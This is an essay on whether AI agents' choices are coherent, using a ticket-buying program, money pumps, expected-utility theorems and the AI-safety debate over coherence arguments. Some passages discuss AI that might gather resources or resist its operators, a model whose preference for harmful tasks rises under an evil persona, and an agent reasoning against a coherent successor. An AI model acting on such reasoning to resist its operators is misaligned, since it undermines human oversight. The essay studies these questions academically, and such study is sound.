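# Coherence of AI agents' choices when options have features their models leave out

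## Preferences, coherence and features missing from a model

Decision theorists, who study how an agent's beliefs, values and choices should fit together, call an agent coherent when its preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions. One of these rules out ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. An AI agent, a program that chooses and acts on someone's behalf, compares its options using a model, which is an internal description that records some features of the options and omits the rest. Observers have their own descriptions of the options, and the people the agent acts for may care about features that neither description includes. Choices that look contradictory under one description can therefore be consistent under another, and an agent whose choices are consistent under its own model can still serve people badly because the model omits something they care about.

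Take a travel agent program that buys tickets for a traveller. The traveller is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent chooses. The program scores each ticket as minus the price in pounds minus 20 times the duration in hours, and buys the ticket with the highest score. In effect it pays up to £20 to save an hour, and the traveller is happy with that rate. But the program does not record whether a ticket is refundable, which the traveller values at £40. Two tickets are on sale:

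| | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £100 | £120 |
| Duration | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Refundable | No | Yes |
| Program's score | −160 | −180 |
| Value to the traveller | −160 | −140 |

The program buys A, and the traveller would have been £20 better off with B. Refundability is a missing feature here because the tickets differ in it and the agent's model does not record it. Such gaps are hard to avoid. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a principal cannot specify her preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision a language model will face.

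A different problem arises when the program does record refundability, adding 40 to the score of any refundable ticket, but the auditor who checks its purchases logs only price and duration. On Monday the program paid £120 for a three-hour journey when another three-hour journey was on sale for £100. On Tuesday, offered the same prices and durations, it bought the £100 ticket. In the log, the program's preference appears to reverse, because the log omits that Monday's £120 ticket was refundable and Tuesday's was not. Refundability is here an unrecorded feature, one that the agent responds to but the observer's description leaves out.

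In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models thousands of choices between New York hotels and presented every choice in two orders. Five of the models, all fairly small, chose the hotel listed earlier in 88 to 100% of cases. An observer who recorded prices, stars and reviews but not the order would see such a model choose one hotel over another and then do the opposite. If the observer also recorded the order, they would see that the model usually picks the hotel listed earlier. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports shopping experiments on 17 models. In 14 of them, a higher customer rating raised the chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points, and price mattered far more when the ratings were matched. Those models would look erratic to an observer who recorded only prices. A customer might want an agent to respond to ratings, but is less likely to want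 it to respond to list order.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the feature. Suppose a cheap journey consists of two separate bookings, so that a late first train makes the second ticket worthless. The program has no field for this, the auditor's log has no column for it, and the traveller has never thought about it. Comparing the three descriptions won't reveal it, though a missed connection might. *Making decisions in large worlds* draws on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can always plan for every contingency before you act, and large worlds, where you can't plan for some contingencies until they arise. Savage held that his theory of rational choice was valid only in small worlds.

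### Preference, utility and lotteries

An agent prefers A to B if it ranks A above B, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them exactly level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines both notions using a single relation, "at least as good as", here written ≽. An agent prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. The ticket program is indifferent between a three-hour journey for £100 and a two-hour journey for £120, since both score −160.

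A utility function assigns each option a number, so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A ≽ B. The program's score is a utility function. When the tickets' outcomes are certain, any other numbers that put the tickets in the same order would rank them equally well.

Risk makes the sizes of the numbers matter. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with given probabilities, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

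EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose a £100 ticket on an unreliable line means a two-hour journey with probability 3/4 and a six-hour journey with probability 1/4. The outcomes score −140 and −220, so the expected utility is −160, the same as for a certain three-hour journey at the same price. This calculation isn't meaningful if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the two gambles.

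The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart tickets are in utility. The worst ticket gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. A middling ticket's utility is the chance of winning the best ticket, and otherwise getting the worst, that the agent finds exactly as good as having the middling ticket for certain. If that chance is 3/4, the middling ticket has a utility of 3/4.

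### The four conditions and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, that an agent's preferences must meet for us to be able to describe the agent as maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The ticket program satisfies this because it gives every ticket a number, and any two numbers compare.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that ranks the train at least as high as the coach, and the coach at least as high as the ferry, must rank the train at least as high as the ferry.
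- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A traveller who ranks a fast journey above a slow one, and the slow one above a night in the station, will find some chance of that night at which gambling on the fast journey is level with the slow one.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing each with the same chance of the same third outcome leaves the order unchanged. If ticket A is better than ticket B, it is still better when a strike is equally likely to cancel either journey.

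Completeness and transitivity both have critics. A person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and some philosophers consider such a preferential gap perfectly rational. A sensible-looking rule can easily break transitivity. For example, a program might buy the cheaper of two tickets unless their prices differ by less than £15, in which case it buys the faster. If the options are four hours for £100, three hours for £110 and two hours for £120, it takes the £110 ticket over the £100 one, the £120 over the £110, and the £100 over the £120. A trader could exploit this cycle with a money pump, a series of swaps that the program accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own ranking.

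The best-known challenge to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of $2,400, and replacing that $2,400 with nothing gives the second pair, so choosing this way violates Independence. People who do so often see nothing wrong with it. Some theorists explain the pattern by the regret of turning down a sure $2,400 and ending up with nothing, a feature that the dollar amounts leave out.

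The theorem, from 1944, concerns preferences over all the lotteries that can be formed from a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the score can be in pence or pounds. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, and it doesn't specify what the outcomes are. If the ticket program ranks gambles by their average score, its preferences meet all four conditions over journeys described by price and duration, and it still buys ticket A.

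### When two options are the same

An observer must decide which options are the same before applying any of these conditions. The auditor treated Monday's £120 ticket and Tuesday's £120 ticket as one option that came up twice. If they are different options, the program never reversed a preference. The conditions therefore apply to options as the observer describes them, and an error in that description can make a verdict of incoherence wrong.

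A description can wrongly treat two options as one, as the auditor's log does, or one option as two. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* lists a principle against the second error, called frame invariance. Under this principle, an agent's evaluation of an act should not depend on how someone describes its consequences. A program breaks this rule if it ranks a £120 fare lower when the website displays it as £100 plus a £20 booking fee, provided the fee differs from the fare in no way that matters. If the operator refunds fares but not booking fees, the two displays may describe different tickets.

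Savage's version of expected utility theory needs outcomes that are specific in every way that matters for their evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to be an outcome, but "I drink lemonade in hot weather" may be specific enough. Price and duration are specific enough for the ticket program, because nothing else changes its score, but not for the traveller. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) examines the problems that arise when outcomes are described too coarsely. It starts by observing that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility when the agent explicitly models all uncertainties, but do not show that doing so is optimal within a bounded model.

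The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. But an observer who is free to add features to the description of the options can make any apparent inconsistency disappear, a move known as redescription.

Experimenters decide which features an option has every time they score a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster had language models choose between financial assets and found near-perfect transitivity. They also found that adding a plainly inferior third asset could shift how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. They count this shift as a violation because they regard those two assets as unchanged, which is a natural reading but still a decision about which features an asset has.

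### Preferences in choices and preferences in the head

How much an observer can learn about an agent's description of its options depends on what a preference is. Many economists work with revealed preference, an approach that Paul Samuelson began in 1938, on which preferring A to B means choosing A when B is available. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. An agent that has to pick something will always reveal a ranking, so on Samuelson's account its preferences are automatically complete. On the philosophers' account they may be incomplete, because the agent can pick A only because it must pick something, without having judged A to be at least as good as B.

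The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* counts machines, along with plants and institutions, among the agents that have no states of mind, so an observer can only reconstruct their preferences from their choices. Much current research on language models infers preferences this way. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose. The 20 models in the study had to begin the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. They chose the shorter version of a task more readily when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative.

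Other researchers study the scores a language model computes internally for every possible next fragment of text. When the only permitted replies are "A" and "B", the gap between their scores indicates which option the model favours and by how much. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from models with public weights, and estimated the same quantities from repeated choices where a company keeps the internals hidden. They define completeness as the probability that the reply is one of the permitted labels. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still lack a preference in the philosophers' sense.

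Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched for what they call an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, as opposed to what it is like. They inferred a utility for each of several thousand tasks from the choices of the model Gemma-3-27B, then found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. Pushing the activity along this direction for one task and against it for the other moved the chance that the model picked the first task from about 1% to about 99%. Pushing equally hard along a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that an internal quantity tracks the ranking and drives the choice, whether or not it counts as a state of mind. The quantity also depends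 on context. By default it was lower for harmful tasks than for benign ones, but it was higher for harmful tasks when the model was instructed to play an evil character, so an observer who never saw the instruction would record a preference reversal.

Anyone can read the ticket program's formula and see that it has no term for refundability. A language model has no such formula to read, so observers have to find out by experiment which features it responds to.

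### Incoherence, error and bad values

An agent can disappoint its principal without being incoherent. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, draws the usual distinction between substantive and structural rationality. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports. Structural rationality, or coherence, is having attitudes that fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Structural Rationality*, several philosophers distinguish the two so they can call incoherence irrational without implying that having an immoral aim gives someone a reason to pursue it.

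A program that misreads a £180 fare as £80 has made an error, but its preferences may still be coherent. If its developer adds the seller's commission to the score, the program has bad values from the traveller's point of view, but it ranks tickets by them consistently. The program with the £15 threshold is incoherent even by its own description of the tickets, because its preferences form a cycle over the price and duration it records. The original program fits none of these descriptions well, because it reads fares correctly, ranks tickets consistently and trades money against time at the traveller's own rate.

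Real systems can also choose consistently without sharing the same values. Kireyev found that more capable models chose hotels more consistently, but capability did not predict whether a model favoured low prices or high quality. Among the most decisive models, the average price per night ranged from $247 to $346 on identical tasks, so they cannot all suit the same traveller, even if they are all coherent.

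Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report in their survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, that AI researchers have no agreed definition of a rational agent, so there is no standard definition to settle such cases. They add that language models can appear irrational because people evaluate them by metrics that differ from their training goals. A similar mismatch can arise when the program and the people judging it describe the options differently. Buying ticket A over ticket B is faultless under the program's description but a £20 loss under the traveller's. An auditor whose description differs from the program's can also find a contradiction in a program that has none. People who disagree about when such choices are incoherent or irrational are disagreeing about whose description should be used to judge them.

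## The view that exploitable choices are incoherent

On this view, an agent's choices are incoherent when its own preferences can lead it, through steps it takes willingly, to a sure loss. People who disagree about how to describe the agent's options might still agree that something has gone wrong when it ends up worse off by its own ranking. This criticism doesn't depend on what the agent should value. Two travellers may disagree about whether an hour is worth £20 without either being mistaken, but a traveller who wants to keep her money has no reason to pay £3 to get back the ticket she started with.

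### A cycle that costs £3

The ticket program with the £15 threshold picks the faster of two tickets when their prices are close and the cheaper otherwise. It therefore prefers ticket A (two hours, £120) to B (three hours, £110), B to C (four hours, £100), and C to A. Suppose it also picks the cheaper of two equally fast tickets.

The program holds A, and a trader offers three swaps, each at the difference in ticket price plus a £1 fee.

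| Swap | What the program compares | Its choice | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | 2 hours for £120, or 4 hours for £101 | Gap of £19, so the cheaper: C | £1 |
| C for B | 4 hours for £100, or 3 hours for £111 | Gap of £11, so the faster: B | £2 |
| B for A | 3 hours for £110, or 2 hours for £121 | Gap of £11, so the faster: A | £3 |

The program gets £20 back on the first swap and pays £10 extra on each of the others, so the differences in ticket price cancel out. It ends up with A again but has £3 less. It ranks this below having A and the £3, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

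*Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Gustafsson (2022), opens with a version from 1955. A dean offers a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart, so his preferences form the same kind of cycle as the program's. If he pays the dean $20 each time he swaps to an offer he prefers, after three swaps he has paid $60 and is back at his original offer.

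### An agent that sees the swaps coming

This pump works only if the program judges each swap as though no other will follow. An agent that knows the whole series can reason backwards from the end, which is called backward induction. At the third swap, it would give up B for A. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending with A and three fees paid, while refusing it means keeping C with one fee paid, which the agent prefers. So it makes the first swap and stops. It has not lost out, because it has paid £1 for a ticket it prefers to the one it had. Gustafsson finds the simple pump unconvincing for this reason. He adds that losing out to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

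Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rebuilt the pump for agents that look ahead, and Gustafsson's book calls the result the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A and knows from the start which offers are coming:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A, pays £1, and the offers end | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It swaps A for B, and the offers end | It gets offer 3 |
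| 3 | It swaps A for C | It keeps A |

The agent prefers C to A, so it would accept offer 3. Refusing offer 2 therefore means ending with C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore means ending with B, and since the agent prefers A with £1 less to B, it accepts offer 1 and pays the £1. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. The ticket program, if it could look ahead, would pay any fee below £5, because a £5 fee would widen the gap between A and B to £15. If an agent's preferences stay cyclic when its wealth changes slightly, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

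Oddly, this version doesn't work on a short-sighted agent, which refuses offers 1 and 2, accepts offer 3 and gets C for free. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Gustafsson's later article *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated* starts from the fact that each pump works on only some kinds of agent.

The argument that cyclic preferences are irrational rests on six assumptions, which *Money-Pump Arguments* spells out:

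- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. It has to trust its own future rationality only at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. An older foresight pump needed that trust to survive irrational choices as well, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider implausible.
- Separability: only outcomes the agent can still reach bear on a choice. At offer 3, it makes no difference that the agent refused offer 1.
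- A margin: an agent that prefers one option to another would pay at least some small amount to get it.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Possibility: someone could really make this series of offers with these options.
- No luck: preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all situations, even if no trader ever turns up.

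A common objection is to separability. A resolute agent could plan at the outset to refuse all three offers, and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson considers six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers C to A when offer 3 arrives, sticking to the plan means choosing against its own preference. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it no longer has the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to rule out. And if the plan makes it unable to accept, it faces a different decision problem. That last reply works better against a philosopher than against an engineer, who can install a rule that the program never pays for a ticket it already holds. The trader then earns nothing from the first offer, though the program's preferences may still be irrational.

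### Why strong optimisation might remove incoherence

AI researchers took up money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system exploited if it loses resources without a compensating benefit by its own values. Markets and natural selection, he argues, remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself would consider every weakness it might have and remove them all, unless that took too many resources. In the limit, it would behave like an agent that maximises expected utility.

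Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His example is an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it prefers each city to the one before. Programmers would notice the wasted $150 even if they knew no decision theory, and a training process that rewards good results would favour agents that stayed put. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation, so he limits his conclusion to waste that people can foresee. If a person can predict that a system will waste money in a particular way, a highly capable system can predict it too and stop.

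Arbital applies the same test to choices like the ones Allais described. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the agent wins $1 million on 90 to 99; if it is set to B, the agent wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B. If the first die then comes up 9, A gives a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. If the first die shows anything else, the agent wins nothing under either setting and has lost a penny. In either case, it would have done better to leave the switch at A.

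An agent can waste resources even if no one is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate is consistent with all her trades. He argues that whenever an agent's trades fit no consistent set of rates, some rearrangement of them would leave it with more of something and no less of anything else.

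Evidence from language models so far fits the argument's prediction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones, and work from 2025 in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility. These results don't show that the threat of losses made the models more consistent, since they might have improved because they understood the questions better. The 2025 work also found that some of the models had unappealing goals, which no money pump could reveal.

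Yudkowsky lists several ways the prediction could fail. Some incoherence may be so harmless that removing it isn't worth even a little computing power. Developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware while preventing it from modifying itself. There may also be a better way of making decisions that nobody has discovered yet and that looks incoherent by present standards. He concludes that a safe way of developing AI should not depend on advanced systems becoming coherent.

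### A theorem that fixes what the agent cares about

One objection to money-pump arguments is that real agents rarely meet traders who would exploit them. John Wentworth and David Lorell answer it in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a 2024 post whose result involves no trades or adversaries. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states and always knows which state it is in. The current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has any value.

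Suppose a program moves a traveller among London, Paris and Rome. It can get her from any city to any other in a day, and its goal depends only on where she is on Sunday. Its policy is to leave her where she is. If this policy is the best possible, London must be at least as good a final city as Paris, because the program could have taken her from London to Paris and didn't. Paris must likewise be at least as good as London, since it could also have made the reverse trip, and the same reasoning applies to Rome. The policy can therefore be best only if all three cities are equally good, in which case every other policy is just as good.

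The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is the highest value the agent can reach from there:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), taken over every state S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest such value. If the agent can move to either X or Y from two different states, and it picks X from one and Y from the other, its policy is optimal only if V(X) ≥ V(Y) and V(Y) ≥ V(X), so the two values must be equal. The final states it goes on to reach from X and from Y must then be equally valuable too. If contradictory choices like this link all the final states in a chain, all the final states must have the same value. According to the theorem, the policies that produce such a chain are exactly those that are optimal only if every final state is equally good.

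The view that exploitable choices are incoherent rules out fewer policies than it may seem to. One contradictory pair of choices shows only that the agent must value two outcomes equally if its policy is optimal. The result extends to nearly optimal policies, but the proof fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in, as most real agents are.

The theorem also depends on assigning value only to the final outcome. If the traveller dislikes packing, leaving her in place is sensible, but the theorem doesn't count packing because it happens before the end. Wentworth and Lorell stress that if an observer can assign value to earlier steps at will, every policy is optimal for something. A reader commenting on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect an actual superintelligence to belong to the restricted class of agents for which coherence is informative. The theorem gives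 no reason to expect this. To use it, an observer must already know what the agent is trying to achieve, and can then check only whether its policy makes sense as a way of achieving it.

### What immunity costs

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. Part of his case is that coherent preferences protect an agent less than they seem to. To exploit an agent's incoherent preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who meets all these conditions can usually exploit the agent in another way. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power and states make threats, and these methods also work on agents with coherent preferences. Bales also points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences,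 yet companies survive in fierce competition.

Making a system immune to exploitation also takes effort that developers could have spent on improving something else, such as its reasoning about finance. An agent with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle must lack at least one of those preferences. The successor might prefer A to C, and would then pay to move from C to A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

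The drawback of coherence most relevant to missing features is the computation it requires. Maximising expected utility becomes intractable when an agent describes the possible states of the world in fine detail. A travel plan that depends on 20 events, each of which may or may not happen, has more than a million possible states. Some researchers argue that the difficulty also applies to agents that merely behave as if they maximised expected utility, since they must have solved the same problem somehow. An agent can reduce the computation by using a coarser description, but that description omits some of the world's complexity. Pressure to be coherent could therefore encourage a designer to leave features out. The original ticket program is easy to keep consistent partly because it records only price and duration.

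Bales makes a weaker prediction, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximate coherence, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's view, since he too allowed for the computation that coherence requires. According to AI Impacts (2021), this pressure works without outside help only if the agent can detect its incoherence, faces a realistic loss large enough to make fixing it a priority, responds to that loss by becoming coherent, and can change its preferences. The third condition is not trivial, because an agent could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, given that each exchange was an improvement. These points limit what an engineer can predict from Gustafsson's argument that cyclic preferences are irrational even if no trader ever exploits them, but they don't weaken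 the argument itself.

### No pump for continuity

Money pumps don't support continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. A traveller violates continuity if she would rather take a slow journey than gamble on a fast one with any chance, however small, of a night in the station. If she already holds such a gamble, a trader could charge her £1 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of the night in the station, and the same £1 if the chance were one in a billion. That may be a poor bargain, but it isn't a sure loss, because the £1 reduces her risk.

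*Money-Pump Arguments* presents this argument for continuity as almost a money pump, and still finds it compelling. Bales is less convinced. He imagines an AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so might pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the system ought to value, which is the question this approach was meant to avoid. Without continuity, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not apply, so avoiding sure losses does not by itself make an agent an expected utility maximiser in their sense. The money pump for completeness also needs further assumptions, which critics dispute. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that the theorems usually cited do not state that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies.

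### Whether the last A is the first A

A money pump also requires the agent to buy back the same option it gave up. Suppose the taxi passenger had breakfast in San Francisco, attended a meeting in San Jose and went home to Berkeley to sleep. She took the same three rides and paid the same $150, but she didn't pay to return to the option she started with, because being in Berkeley after the meeting is a different option from being there before it. Yudkowsky's fruit example depends on the same assumption. He notes that an agent may prefer some apples to others, and if Alice's last five apples are ripe and her first eight were not, she may have traded well.

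Gustafsson considers this objection to the Upfront Money Pump. An agent might prefer A with £1 less to B, yet prefer B to "A with £1 less when I could have kept A for free". It would then refuse the first offer and avoid the pump. Gustafsson replies that if we could redescribe outcomes without limit, we could excuse any series of choices. He proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He also argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having passed up a free A, since that opportunity is a sunk cost by the time the agent makes the later choices.

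This reply defends the money-pump argument by limiting what an agent may rationally care about. The claim that exploitable agents are making a mistake no matter what they value therefore needs a qualification, because the critic must already have decided which differences between the first A and the last A the agent may rationally care about.

The threshold program records only price and duration, and the two-hour ticket it gets back has the same price and duration as the one it gave up. Judged by those two features, it has paid £3 for nothing. Suppose the first ticket was non-refundable and the last one is refundable. A program that recorded refundability might make the same three swaps for good reason, and an auditor who logged only price and duration would wrongly report a money pump. The threshold program doesn't record refundability, so by its own ranking it has still lost £3, but the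 traveller, who values refundability at £40, is £37 better off.

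## The view that any choices can be redescribed as coherent

The threshold program's three swaps were a waste only if its final ticket was the same option as its first. Some writers conclude that calling choices incoherent means nothing until someone specifies which differences between options count. They rely on a short proof that any choices maximise some utility function if an observer may freely add features to the options.

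### Labelling options with their menus

Call a set of options on offer a menu, and suppose an agent picks exactly one option from each menu M. An observer can describe an option by what it is and which menu it is on, so that ticket A on a menu with B and ticket A on a menu with C become two different options. The observer then assigns these utilities:

u(x, M) = 1 if the agent picks x from M, and 0 if it does not

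On every menu, the utility function u assigns 1 to the labelled option the agent picks and 0 to the rest, so the agent's choices always maximise u. The preferences that u represents are complete and transitive because u gives every labelled option a number. They also satisfy continuity and independence if the observer ranks lotteries over labelled options by their expected utility. If the agent picks differently from the same menu on different days, the observer adds the date to the label.

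For the program with the £15 threshold, the result looks like this:

| Menu | Program's choice | Utilities of the labelled options |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A from this menu 1, B from this menu 0 |
| B and C | B | B from this menu 1, C from this menu 0 |
| C and A | C | C from this menu 1, A from this menu 0 |

Under the old description, the program preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The new description has six options instead of three, and each appears on only one menu, so no choice can conflict with another.

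Labels like these are sometimes sensible. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two examples from Sen. In one, a guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one when there is also a large slice. In the other, someone accepts an invitation to tea, then declines it on learning that the host is also offering cocaine. Both people break a basic consistency condition, that an option picked from a menu should still be picked after some of the rejected options are removed. The guest follows a rule of politeness, never to take the largest slice, and which slice that is depends on the menu. The person invited to tea learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

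Once the observer includes the menu in the description of each option, neither person breaks the condition. Baccelli and Mongin object that both people satisfy it only vacuously, because it compares menus that share options and the relabelled menus share none. This redescription therefore only permits the guest's choice, and Baccelli and Mongin would like one under which the condition requires it.

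### Utility functions over whole histories

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a similar construction against the argument that advanced AI must behave like a maximiser of expected utility. His label is everything that has happened so far. An agent's policy determines which action it takes after each possible history, so an observer can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not

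An agent that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. This scoring needs a small change when the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose its policy is to switch itself off today, but to buy tickets on any later day that it is still running. If it stayed on, it would miss one point today but gain one on each later day, so it could score more in total by breaking its policy. The observer can prevent this by giving 1 to complete histories in which every action follows the policy, and 0 to all others.

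Shah's examples include a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always takes whichever option has the label "A". Both maximise expected utility in this sense, though neither seems to want anything and it is hard to see what exploiting them would involve. So if we know only that a system maximises the expected value of some utility function, we cannot infer anything about whether it will gather resources, resist its operators or twitch at random.

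The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic is also unconvincing here. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might mean giving 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The warning applies to functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people want from their lives, and Shah regards those as a small and special class.

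He adds that if an agent could predict everything perfectly, lotteries would drop out of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and little would remain except transitivity. He doubts that anyone could derive a danger to humanity from transitivity. He does expect people to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he bases this on facts about people and how they develop AI.

### World-states and trajectories

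A natural response is to forbid utility functions that depend on the past. Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, examined this response in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions concern an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never face, whereas the prediction that advanced AI will look coherent concerns what it does over time. Ngo tried two definitions of coherent behaviour to connect the conditions to the prediction.

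- On the first, outcomes are world-states, meaning snapshots of the whole universe at an instant. Each state has a fixed value, and the utility of being in it is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. An agent behaves coherently if, for some assignment of values, it has always taken the action with the highest expected utility.
- On the second, outcomes are world-trajectories, meaning complete ways for the universe to unfold from beginning to end. An agent behaves coherently if some utility function over trajectories fits all its choices.

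In Ngo's version of Yudkowsky's example, a traveller pays $50 a leg to go from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back. She is coherent on the second definition, because she may prefer trajectories in which she travels in a circle. By the same reasoning, every agent is coherent, since some function always gives the highest utility to the trajectories in which the agent made the choices it did.

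On the first definition, she looks incoherent if she could have stayed in any of the three cities. She paid to leave each of them, but one must be at least as good for her as the others, and she would have done best to stay there and save the fare.

The first definition is too strict, however. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the universe with enough information to settle whether she succeeded, because the records may have vanished or been forged. A musician who wants to play a song from start to finish doesn't get what he wants by playing the last note while falsely believing that he played the rest. These preferences are about trajectories, as are most moral rules about how to act. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about states.

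The traveller's choices also do not count as incoherent under the definition. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older, she remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. She started in state F and ended in a different state, F′, so she never paid to return to the state she started in. No series of choices returns an agent to exactly the same state, because at the very least its memories change along the way. The observer cannot always dismiss a change in memory as trivial, since an agent may sensibly pay to visit a place and come back if it learns something there.

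In ordinary life people ignore most such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of inconsistent preferences, even though you end up with both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. But an agent could care enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television, without violating the theorems.

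Ngo later revised the argument and found two more gaps in the state-based definition. Any behaviour fits the preferences of an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. And an agent that is uncertain about the world need only do what is best according to its beliefs, which an observer also has to guess. For example, a program that turns down a free upgrade might believe that upgraded seats collapse. For any finite record of choices, some strange set of initial beliefs makes them all sensible. Ngo came to doubt the details of his two definitions, but he still concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

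### What a useful model has to rule out

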